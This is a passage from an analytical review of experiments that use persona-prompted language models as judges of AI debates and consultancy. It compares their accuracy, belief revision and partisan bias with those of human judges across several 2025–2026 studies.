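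It's also unclear whether the agreement table describes the judges with hidden personas or those with known personas, because Rahman and colleagues label them only "personalized". The choice hardly matters here, because using the higher accuracy of 78.5% raises the expected agreement only from 61.0% to 61.5%.

The accuracy figures may not come from the same sessions as the agreement figures. Each agreement rate corresponds to a whole number of sessions out of 448, or out of the relevant subgroup, but the accuracy figures of 69.8%, 77.3% and 78.5% do not, so the researchers must have used a somewhat different set of verdicts or averaged them differently. A discrepancy of a point or two wouldn't close the gap between the two judges.

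Finally, the person and the model judged different versions of the debate. Each judge asks the debaters its own questions, so the arguments diverge after the first round, although the paper describes the procedures as identical. Some disagreements may therefore reflect the quality of the debate rather than a difference between the judges. This problem affects both the plain judge and the persona judge. A cleaner test would give the model the transcript the person read, including the person's questions.

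### Why personas seemed to help after consultancy

After consultancy, personas raised agreement with people by 12.5 points, from 52.2% to 64.7%, far more than chance would produce. Higher accuracy can't explain the increase. People were right 60.0% of the time, so a judge with accuracy *q* and unrelated errors would be expected to agree with them at a rate of 0.4 + 0.2*q*. Even a perfect judge would match them on only 60%. The plain judge's 52.2% is the rate expected from a judge with 61% accuracy and unrelated errors.

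So the persona judges had something in common with the people besides being right. It could be their beliefs, but a simpler possibility is that both tended to accept what the consultant said. In the reported sessions, people ended up on the consultant's side in 327 of 448, or 73%. A judge that always sided with the consultant would have matched people 73% of the time, assuming the consultant argued for the same side in both runs. It would have beaten the persona judges by more than eight percentage points without any information about the person.

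A judge that sided with the consultant 82% of the time, regardless of the claim or the person, would match people on 0.73 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.18, or about 65% of claims, which is the observed rate. It would also come close to the observed rate for each group. Mainstream participants sided with the consultant in 78% of sessions and sceptics in 67%, so such a judge would match 68% of mainstream participants' verdicts and 61% of sceptics'. The persona judges matched 67.4% and 62.0%.

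Deference to the consultant alone would produce nearly the same table, but the paper doesn't report how often the persona judges sided with it, so we can't tell whether they simply deferred. The rule about sources might encourage deference, since the consultant could cite web addresses for whichever side it had to argue. If the judges did defer, the personas made the model more like people in one general respect, the tendency to believe a confident adviser who has no opponent. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't mean that the judge had learned what a particular 58-year-old thinks.

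In a debate, two advocates contradict each other, so a judge can't agree with people just by being trusting, and the personas lose their advantage.

### Comparisons that would settle more

We can't tell whether 66% is good without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two sceptics of the same age and politics would agree on only 65% of these claims, a persona judge at 66% is about as good a copy as such a description allows, but if they would agree on 80%, the judge could be improved. Rahman and colleagues don't report this rate, though it could probably be calculated from their data. They had 448 debate sessions and at most 121 claims, so several people must have judged many of the same claims.

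The study has one other baseline, each person's own first verdict. After debate, people kept their first verdict 74% of the time, so it predicted their final verdict better than either model judge did. After consultancy, they kept it 63% of the time, which made it about as good a predictor as the persona judge.

The comparison is a little unfair to the persona judges, because their prompts didn't include the person's first verdict. But it shows that thirteen answers about COVID-19, plus the person's age, income, religion and so on, gave the model less information about the outcome than one answer about the claim itself would have. Researchers could add the first verdict to the persona, but they would then have to show that the judge predicts which verdicts will change, since repeating the first verdict would already score 74%.

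The same data would also allow a direct test of whether the model uses the persona, which overall agreement rates can't provide even after careful adjustment. When two participants reached opposite verdicts on the same claim, researchers could check whether each persona judge agreed with its own participant or the other one. Difficulty, accuracy and a general tendency to trust the consultant would affect agreement with either participant equally, at least if the consultant argued the same side both times. A judge with no information about the individuals would agree with its own participant half the time, so a higher rate would be evidence of fidelity.

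### The stated beliefs covered only some of the claims

A persona can only help if it contains something relevant to the claim. The researchers tried to ensure this by having GPT-4o match claims to survey questions by meaning, but the paper's ten example claims suggest that the matches were often loose. The survey directly covers one claim, that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. Two concern spread by people without symptoms, which the survey also covers, and one compares cloth masks with surgical ones. The other six have no direct counterpart among the thirteen questions. They include claims that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure, that pregnant women face a higher risk of severe illness and that flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses.

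A participant's views on masks and vaccines barely help the model predict that person's verdict on the antibody claim. The model can still agree with the person, but mostly by giving the correct answer or one that many people find intuitive. If many claims were like this, the study was not a very demanding test of personas, and personas may have failed to improve agreement after debate partly because they had little bearing on the verdicts.

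The human results support the same conclusion. Before the debates, sceptics were right about specific claims 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%, even though the two groups disagree about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. These averages can't show whether the groups were wrong about different claims. But they give no sign that a sceptical outlook made people's verdicts much less accurate, so a model that exaggerated that outlook would be unlikely to match their accuracy.

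Rahman and colleagues did not publish agreement broken down by claim, which would help here. If personas improve agreement on hydroxychloroquine but not on bats, they work where they contain the relevant belief, and this effect is obscured in the overall average. If they don't improve agreement even on hydroxychloroquine, the model either doesn't use the answer stated in the persona or abandons it once the debaters present their evidence.

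### Are persona judges promising supervisors?

Rahman and colleagues conclude from the accuracy figures that persona judges have potential as supervisors of the most capable AI models. A supervisor doesn't need to resemble anyone, so their low fidelity doesn't count against them. If persona judges are right 78.5% of the time and people 70.1%, the persona judges are the better supervisors on these claims.

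It's less clear that the persona explains the result. The rule about sources may have contributed, and so may GPT-4o's existing knowledge. The claims come from public research on COVID-19, much of which may have been in the model's training data, and the paper doesn't report persona judges' accuracy before a debate. Perhaps the personas helped the model recall or apply that knowledge. That would be useful for fact-checking, but supervision matters most when the judge can't reach the answer without relying on the arguments.

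The judge was also the same model as the debaters. The debaters had web sources that the judge lacked, which gave them some advantage, but the experiment didn't test whether a persona helps a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than GPT-4o, could have provided that test, but it judged only without a persona. Its accuracy was 70.7% after debate but 19 points lower after consultancy, which is close to chance, so it depended heavily on having two sides to compare.

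Plain GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. A persona would not obviously prevent this, and the paper reports the effect of speaking order only for plain judges. Since debaters in this study always spoke in turn, running each debate in both orders would show whether persona judges have the same weakness.

A useful experiment would compare four GPT-4o judges on the same debate transcripts: one with neither the persona nor the rule about sources, one with only the rule, one with only the persona, and one with both. If the rule alone brought accuracy to 77%, developers could replace the personas with a sentence of instructions. If the persona alone did so, researchers could test which part of it helps, for example by giving each judge a randomly chosen participant's profile. If these mismatched personas raised accuracy just as much, the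 gain could not depend on matching each judge to the particular person it stands in for.

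## Do persona judges change their minds in a debate as people do?

The evidence so far suggests that persona judges mostly don't change their minds as people do. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected about a third of the people who started with a wrong answer. Large models given a false belief were more firmly wrong at the start, and debate corrected only 4% to 26% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. Two of these models became significantly more accurate overall, but when given a false belief they also abandoned most of their initially correct answers, which people did much less often.

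### From a general belief to a specific verdict

Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which most people would have a hunch but little knowledge. They chose ten: supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, embryo models made without sperm or egg, exascale computers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement. They also wrote a true and a false statement on each of ten narrower subtopics per topic, which gave 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

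In the supersonic aircraft example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. Banning aircraft that don't exist makes little sense, so a mistaken judge will lean towards the rival statement about exploratory research.

In the published debate, one side points to Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. The other side replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." To accept the true statement, the judge has to change the specific answer and, by implication, give up the general belief.

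The same example shows a weakness in the questions, which the researchers wrote themselves and did not have experts check. The United States did spend public money on a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the funding in 1971, so the "false" statement is partly true. The ban came in 1973, three years before Concorde's first commercial flight, so there was hardly an existing market to constrain. A judge marked wrong on this question may therefore know more than one marked right. Flaws like this affect people and models alike, but they make it less certain that every "correction" moves a judge towards the truth.

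The human judges were native English speakers recruited online. They answered the general question, then the specific one with a confidence from 0 to 100. They then read one debate and answered the specific question again. Each person judged only one debate, so they couldn't improve with practice, which the COVID-19 judges may have done. The main debate condition had 92 people, 47 grounded and 45 erroneous.

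### A third of the mistaken people came round

Debate raised these people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Grounded people went from 61.7% to 70.2% and erroneous people from 20.0% to 44.4%.

At the start, 38 of the 92 people were right and 54 were wrong. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 (35%) and misled 4 of the 38 (11%). It corrected 13 of the 36 mistaken people who held a false general belief (36%) and 6 of the 18 who held a true one (33%). A false general belief made people more likely to start out wrong, but there is no sign in these small samples that it made them harder to correct.

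The overall gain is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the gain among people with mistaken beliefs is not (p = 0.163). Both p-values are adjusted for the many tests in the study. Without that adjustment, 13 corrections against 2 losses would give a p-value of about 0.007, so the evidence for a gain in this group is stronger than it appears from the adjusted p-value.

The low starting point is a bigger concern. The main debate group began at 41%, while people in the study's other four conditions began at 50% to 52%. The gap may be partly due to unlucky guesses, in which case some people would have improved on a second try even without a debate. Two of the other conditions help check this, because people in them also read a debate and gave their own verdict before a group discussion. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

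The gain is therefore probably closer to ten points than to sixteen, but the correction rate hardly changes. Debate corrected 58 of the 167 people who were wrong at first (35%) and misled 25 of the 157 who were right (16%). Among people with a false general belief, it corrected 34 of 103 (33%) and misled 11 of 40 (28%), a result that chance would rarely produce.

These rates are roughly similar to those in the COVID-19 experiment (about 45% and 15%). In both studies, about a quarter of the judges changed their verdict after a debate.

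### An assigned belief fixes the first answer more tightly

Carro and colleagues prompted models with the same general beliefs, true or false, that the people held. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | True general belief | False general belief | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
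| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

Even before the debate, accuracy depended much more on general belief in the persona judges than in people. People with a true general belief were 42 points more accurate than people with a false one. The gap was 78 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall match rates given earlier, 67% in people and 87% in models, reflect the same difference.

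A person's general belief is one of several influences on their choice. They may also half-remember a news story, find one statement better worded, or guess. The models had other information too. Without an assigned belief, these five chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time, but a single sentence in the prompt assigning a belief was enough to override most of that knowledge.

Debate then brought the two groups of people closer together, from 42 points apart to 26. It moved GPT-5.2's two groups further apart, from 70 points to 94, and Claude's slightly further apart, from 78 to 85. But neither Claude's two-point rise with a true belief nor its five-point fall with a false one was significant, so it's safer to conclude that Claude hardly moved than that debate made it worse.

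People in this study also held their beliefs weakly. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and average confidence in the first specific answer was only 58 out of 100, whereas the prompt states the belief without qualification. A model that keeps a false belief might therefore imitate someone with a firm conviction better than someone with a vague hunch about fusion. But the COVID-19 judges who were wrong and highly confident changed their minds a third of the time, more often than any of these models did with a false belief.

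### Two models improved, but not in the way people did

With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. General ability doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-5.2 is newer and stronger than GPT-4o. The study's title is therefore too broad in stating that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not.

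Accuracy can rise by the same amount in very different ways, so it helps to count the changes in each direction. The published percentages give these counts for judges with a false general belief:

| Judge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 165 (4%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
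| GPT-4o | 42 of 163 (26%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 of 186 (6%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 of 191 (21%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

GPT-4o comes closest to people on corrections, and the gap between 26% and 36% could be chance, since the comparison includes only 36 people. But it loses correct answers far more often than people do. When it had chosen the true statement despite its assigned belief, it abandoned that answer after the debate more than two-thirds of the time, and every other model did so at least three-quarters of the time. The human figure for losses is based on only nine people, but in the larger group of 143 people with erroneous beliefs, 11 of the 40 who had chosen the true statement abandoned it, still a far lower rate than any model's.

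Models with a true belief gave few wrong answers before the debate, and the debate corrected most of those, including 26 of GPT-5.2's 27. So whichever belief a model had, answers that conflicted with it before the debate usually agreed with it afterwards. Among people, only 8 of 27 conflicting answers changed to fit the general belief.

One possible explanation is that the model learns from the debate which answer its belief implies. The link between belief and answer isn't always obvious from the statements alone. For instance, one true statement is that the pandemic kept a telescope team from capturing a new image of a black hole, and its false counterpart is that the research stopped because of the pandemic and a perceived lack of progress. The only sign of an earlier image in the true statement is the word "new". But the debaters had to argue from the general beliefs behind their statements,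 so the debate would make the link clear to a model that had missed it.

The prompts could also explain why a model switches. The first question asks only which statement the model thinks is correct, while the question after the debate tells it to rely only on the persona's belief and the arguments. A model that first answered correctly from its own knowledge might therefore switch because the second prompt told it not to use that knowledge.

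In a further condition, the judge read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another subtopic of the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, the judge might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a failed test flight. Claude's answers moved further towards its assigned belief here than in the main condition. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with a false one, and both shifts were significant before correction for multiple tests. The debate had not covered the second question, so Claude couldn't have learned directly from it which answer fitted its belief. This makes the change of instructions a more likely cause, although the debate may also have reinforced the belief in general.

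People again changed in the opposite direction. Among those with a false belief, accuracy on the new question rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, which suggests that some had revised the general belief and not just one answer. But overall accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, with a margin of error from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with guessing.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking each model the second question with its full instructions but no debate. If false-belief judges still gave up their right answers, the debate would not be the cause. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may reflect how models handle the prompt's conflicting instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

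### Why debate might help people more

Models without an assigned belief are a useful comparison because they have no conflicting instruction to stay in character. In that condition, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of significance, and the other three large models did not change significantly. Giving models a persona therefore does not fully explain the lack of improvement.

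Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it provides information the judge lacks. Most people had never heard of the policies and experiments being debated, whereas many of the facts were probably in the models' training data. A model held a false belief because its prompt instructed it to, and new arguments do little to change a belief held for that reason.

The experiment's designers also tentatively suggest that debate may need a moderate gap in ability between debater and judge. Kenton and colleagues had earlier found that model judges did little better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had no private information, and sometimes did worse if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow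 its arguments. The explanation fits people less well, since they gained from debate even though the gap between them and the debater was presumably the largest. The experiment did not vary the gap directly.

### Small open models followed the speaking order

Carro and colleagues also tested three small open models, using belief prompts, randomly drawn demographics and persona capping, which adjusts a model's internal activations towards a character. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for three of their five methods.

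| Model and method | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, belief prompt | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, belief and demographics | 81.0% → 71.0% | 25.2% → 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, capping only | 71.2% → 62.8% | 65.7% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, belief prompt | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, belief and demographics | 81.5% → 73.1% | 36.4% → 5.7% |
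| Qwen2.5 7B, capping only | 67.2% → 57.5% | 63.1% → 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, belief prompt | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, belief and demographics | 80.0% → 62.6% | 13.3% → 14.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, capping only | 61.5% → 28.4% | 23.1% → 34.7% |

Debate did not significantly improve any of these models' accuracy under any method. Accuracy always fell when the persona's belief was true. When it was false, the result depended mostly on the model. Qwen lost most of its remaining correct answers whenever the prompt stated the belief, while Llama and Gemma mostly stayed level or gained a little. Demographics made no consistent difference. Capping alone barely gave the false belief to Llama and Qwen, which both still chose the true statement more than 60% of the time before the debate.

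These averages hide a strong effect of argument order. Each debate appeared in two versions, one with the true side's argument first in every round and one with it second. With a true belief in its prompt, Gemma was right 94.8% of the time when the true side came first and 29.3% when it came second. Llama and Qwen had a weaker preference for the side that argued first. Llama also scored 83.3% in one order and 42.4% in the other without any belief in its prompt, so the personas didn't cause the preference. Claude Sonnet 4 had no significant preference for either order.

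When the true side spoke first, the figure for Llama with a false belief rose from 25.2% to 45.8%, almost the same as the rise from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with false beliefs. A researcher who ran only that version might conclude that Llama changes its mind as people do, but much of the change came from a preference for the first speaker.

### With a single advocate, both changed their minds more

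Under consultancy, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. They changed their minds more often than after a debate (34 of 80 compared with 23 of 92), but about equally in both directions. The consultant corrected 16 of the 39 people who were wrong at first and misled 18 of the 41 who were right. Rahman and colleagues also found more reversals under consultancy than under debate.

Like people, Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs changed its answers more often under consultancy than under debate. It changed 25% of its answers under consultancy and 14% under debate, while people changed 43% and 25%. This is the closest match between Claude and people in the study. A researcher could have used the model to find out which procedure changes people's minds more often, but not how often each one does.

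Claude matches people less closely in the details. Under consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its persona held a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. Human accuracy slipped by two or three points in both groups. This suggests that people in each group moved towards right and wrong answers about equally, whereas the accuracy of Claude's two groups converged.

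The consultancy results also show that Claude could abandon an assigned belief. When assigned a false belief, it corrected 36 of its 178 wrong answers, or 20%, compared with 8% in debate. The consultant argued for the true statement in only half the sessions. If all 36 corrections came from those sessions, the correction rate in them was about 40%.

In a debate, one side always argues for the judge's belief, which may make it easy for the model to stay in character. In consultancy, when the only argument Claude heard was against the belief, it abandoned the belief much more often. People with mistaken beliefs also heard someone defend their view in a debate, but a third of them still changed their minds. The instruction to rely only on the belief and the arguments also applied in consultancy, so it can't by itself explain why Claude kept its belief so firmly in debate.

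### Confidence moved in opposite directions

People's average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after a debate. It rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, although their accuracy did not improve. With assigned beliefs, Claude's confidence fell from about 85 to 81 after debate and to 79 after consultancy. Confidence also fell in the four other large models whenever they had an assigned belief, even in groups whose accuracy rose.

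High confidence also means something different in a model judge than in a person. When Carro and colleagues kept only people's verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. In model judges from the same study's panels, agreeing with the assigned belief added about 10 points of confidence and being right added 3.5, so a model with a false belief was usually less confident when it was right.

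A method that weights verdicts by confidence or sends doubtful cases to a person might work with human judges, but a pilot of it with persona judges would favour the verdicts that best fit the persona, including wrong ones.

### When models copy particular people

Carro and colleagues did not model their personas on individual people, so their results show whether groups change their views by similar amounts, but not whether a model can predict who will change their mind. Two other studies from 2026 tested individuals, but they used written comments instead of debates and mostly covered opinions rather than facts.

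In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, and rated it again. Six models then predicted each person's second rating from the same comments and a persona. The persona included the person's first rating, which the COVID-19 personas lacked, along with their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic.

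When the models were given a person's real first rating, five of the six showed no significant lean in either direction when predicting the second. Individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average, which is a large error on a five-point scale, especially since people often didn't change their rating at all. When the models had to guess the first rating as well, all six produced second ratings that differed significantly from people's. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference.

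The models also seemed to respond to different comments than people did. The correlation between a person's ranking of the three comments and the model's ranking on that person's behalf was close to zero for every model. A model can therefore get the average amount of change right without identifying what changed a particular person's mind.

Pohl and colleagues found that models changed their ratings more often than people but by smaller amounts. In the debate experiments, Claude reversed its verdict less often than people did. These results may be compatible, because moving one step on a five-point scale often leaves a judge on the same side of the question. A judge could therefore change its ratings often and still rarely reverse its verdict. The two studies also used different models and prompts, which might explain the difference instead.

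*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. It pairs each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post, giving 3,016 pairs. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The original post served as the persona, so each model had the person's view and reasons in their own words.

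Even so, the best model, GPT-5.5, matched the poster's reaction only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, matched it 54% of the time. The poster may not have read some of the unsuccessful replies, which would lower the score of even a perfect imitation of the poster.

The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. The study was designed so that posters had accepted half of the replies. The reported error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% and GLM-4.7 about a third. Chen and colleagues found that posters responded more to replies with new content, whereas models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so averaging several models would probably not remove the difference between them and the posters.

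Researchers may be able to control how readily a model changes its mind by giving it a specific rule instead of asking it to revise its view for "sufficiently strong reasons". *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested this in simulated trials with three rounds of evidence. Under one rule, the judge discounts later, weaker evidence that contradicts an earlier commitment. Large models reproduced the patterns the rules predict, while smaller ones were less consistent. A debate judge with such a rule would have a known threshold for changing its mind, but researchers would still have to find out which rule, if any, describes the person it copies.

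## Do persona judges show human partisan bias when they weigh evidence?

A model prompted with a partisan persona is usually biased in the same direction as that kind of partisan. But in comparisons with human results, the bias is often too large or too small, and it doesn't reliably appear and disappear under the same conditions as in people. This evidence comes from surveys and ratings of short messages, not debates.

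Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, such as one's party's position. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which people read a table of results that was easy to misread. Some were told that the table was about a skin cream, and others that it was about gun control. When it was about gun control, even people who were good with numbers tended to misread it if the right answer went against their politics.

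Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a gun control measure and in 80 of 100 cities without one. More cities improved with the measure, but a smaller share of them did (67% against 80%), so the data count against it. A supporter of gun control can stop at the first comparison, while an opponent has a reason to work out the shares. The arithmetic is the same when the numbers describe a skin cream, so a difference in how well people do on the two versions can't come from a lack of skill. A good test of a persona judge would likewise keep the evidence fixed and change only whose side it helps.

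### Partisan personas and political messages

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash and colleagues (2025) gave models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. According to the summary in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026), political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity.

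Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) studied propaganda instead of scientific evidence in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*. They told six small open models to act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user, and asked how likely that user was to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The messages were 7,730 tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear and prejudice. The table gives the average scores from their statistical model.

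| Messages | Typical user | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, plain | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 0.08 |
| Tweets, persuasive | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 | 1.02 |
| News, plain | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.24 |
| News, persuasive | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 | 0.51 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning users' scores were much further apart on persuasive messages than on plain ones, which the researchers call polarisation. In the tweets, nearly all of this polarisation came from the left-leaning user. Persuasion techniques lowered that user's score by 0.94 points and the typical user's by 0.81, but did not change the right-leaning user's score.

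It's hard to tell whether this is motivated reasoning. The persuasive messages were separate from the plain ones, and the analysis didn't account for which side each message favoured. If the propaganda in these datasets more often supports right-wing positions, a model with a right-leaning persona could score it highly just because it matches the persona's views. In the news passages, some of the largest increases under the right-leaning persona were on border security and immigration arrests, which fits that explanation. The study also had no human ratings, so it shows that a one-sentence persona changes how a model rates propaganda, but not that real partisans react the same way.

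Yeste and colleagues avoided the first problem by changing only the name on a message. Earlier research had shown that people judge the same policy differently when it carries a different party's label. The researchers took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, Pedro Sánchez (centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (radical right). They removed the names and had personas judge each post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. The personas ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They had biographies and scores for moral or cultural values but no stated politics, and the researchers used a separate question to place each one on a left-right scale.

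Sánchez's name lowered left-wing personas' support for a post by 0.05 points on a scale from −1 to +1, Feijóo's by 0.12 and Abascal's by 0.29. Among right-wing personas, the drops were 0.13, 0.05 and 0.07. Each comparison uses identical text, so the name must have caused the difference. On posts about corruption, however, left-wing personas marked Sánchez down as much as Feijóo. The effects were modest overall, since a name left the answer unchanged in roughly two-thirds of cases.

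Part of the effect may come from a mismatch between post and name rather than from partisanship. For example, a post that speaks for the government makes little sense under an opposition leader's name. The researchers flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name, and the effect was largest in those cases.

The researchers also compared the personas with 175,764 respondents in 48 Spanish surveys from 2022 to 2026. Over the whole period, left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents each ranked the three leaders in the same order as the matching personas. Ranking three famous politicians is an easy test. The survey ratings also use a different scale from the effects on posts, so the size of the ratings can't be compared with the size of the effects.

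The match also got worse over time. Among right-wing respondents, it held in every survey until the end of 2024 but has held in only 4 of the 20 since then, as Abascal caught up with Feijóo. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, though that may not be the cause. A persona judge could well get its party's loyalties right and still be a year or two out of date.

### Four human experiments, repeated on models

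In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested for a closer resemblance to human reasoning. They used LLMs to repeat four experiments in which American researchers had tried to induce or suppress motivated reasoning. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in 73 conditions.

| Experiment | Subject | What the researchers varied | What people did |
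|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Oil drilling; an immigration bill | Strength of the arguments; how divided the parties were | Followed their party only when the parties were sharply divided |
| 2014 | An energy law | Which party backed it; what people expected to have to justify | Followed their party more if they expected to justify their party loyalty |
| 2015 | Fracking; carbon nanotubes | Scientific information, politicised doubt, warnings and corrections | Lost support after politicised doubt, but less with a warning or correction |
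| 2016 | Tax cuts; an education bill | Party endorsements, party division and personal stakes | Responded to all three |

The main tests used no persona. Ten models from five families read the same material as the participants and answered the same questions, at least 44 times per condition. Where the original results were split by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left.

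They compared averages across conditions using Kendall's tau, which is the share of condition pairs that the model puts in the same order as people minus the share it puts in the opposite order. A model that always agrees with people on which condition raised support more scores 1, and one whose order is unrelated to theirs scores about 0. The measure ignores the size of effects, so a model could exaggerate every effect and still score 1.

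No model's results correlated strongly with people's in any experiment. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, meaning it ordered about three-quarters of the pairs as people did. The same model scored −0.26 on drilling and the immigration bill. Only 3 of the 22 correlations that the researchers could calculate were significantly positive. The models also often got the direction of a change wrong. For drilling and the immigration bill, they correctly predicted whether support would rise, fall or stay about the same in 17% to 54% of conditions, depending on the model.

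The results for ratings of argument strength were similar. In the 2013 experiment, models' ratings correlated moderately with people's, up to 0.52. But some of those arguments were stronger than others, so a model could match people by rating quality alone. The 2016 experiment kept the arguments the same and changed only the information around them, such as which party backed the bill. There the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.18, and none were significant. The models therefore partly agreed with people about which arguments were strong, but there was little sign that the political setting changed the models' ratings as it changed people's.

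These results are weaker evidence against persona judges than they seem, because the model was tested without a persona. A reminder of party loyalty works on people because they have a party, and the model hadn't been assigned one. It didn't react like a Democrat, but the results don't show how it would react if told it was one.

### What changed when the models had demographics

Pate and colleagues report a separate test with personas in an appendix. It covered only the experiment on fracking and nanotubes and used models from two families. Each persona listed traits such as gender, race, age, education, income, ideology, party, strength of party tie and interest in politics. The researchers drew these traits from the original sample's overall distribution, so the personas resembled the participants as a group without copying individual participants.

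The personas changed the models' answers but did not bring them closer to the human pattern. Every correlation with that pattern was below 0.24, and none was significant. Without personas, the models' correlations on the same experiment had ranged from −0.02 to 0.50.

Pate and colleagues take this to suggest that such cues don't affect models even when the models have personas. One experiment with twelve conditions can't support a conclusion that broad. Even the correlation of 0.50 was not statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate resemblance. The cues also cast political doubt on science instead of stating each party's position, which gave a partisan persona less to react to.

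The energy-law experiment would have been a better choice because it names the party that backs the law. The researchers didn't use it because the original paper doesn't report its participants' demographics, but a party label alone would be enough for a first test.

### Models that declined to answer

Many of the models often declined to give an opinion. The researchers dropped a model from a comparison if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition, which removed 18 of the 40 possible correlations. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough in all four experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't answer often enough in any of them.

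Missing answers were concentrated in particular conditions. In the energy-law experiment, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer mainly when told it would have to justify its party loyalty, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined mainly when not told this. In the 2013 experiment, six models often refused in the control condition, where they received no arguments.

Missing answers are a serious problem for measuring bias. If a model doesn't answer when the prompt mentions party loyalty, researchers can't tell whether loyalty mattered, and if it doesn't answer in the control condition, they have no baseline. Asking five of the models to give their reasons before the number produced many more answers, but it didn't bring those answers closer to people's. Asking for a true-or-false verdict on a factual claim may prompt fewer refusals than asking about policy, but anyone who uses persona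 judges on political claims should still check whether missing verdicts cluster in one condition or under one party's persona.

### Partisans who see each other's answers

People also weigh what others on their own side think. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to test this in persona-prompted models and compare the results with human data. The models it used, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-33B, are long out of date, but its design is still useful because it measures bias and accuracy together.

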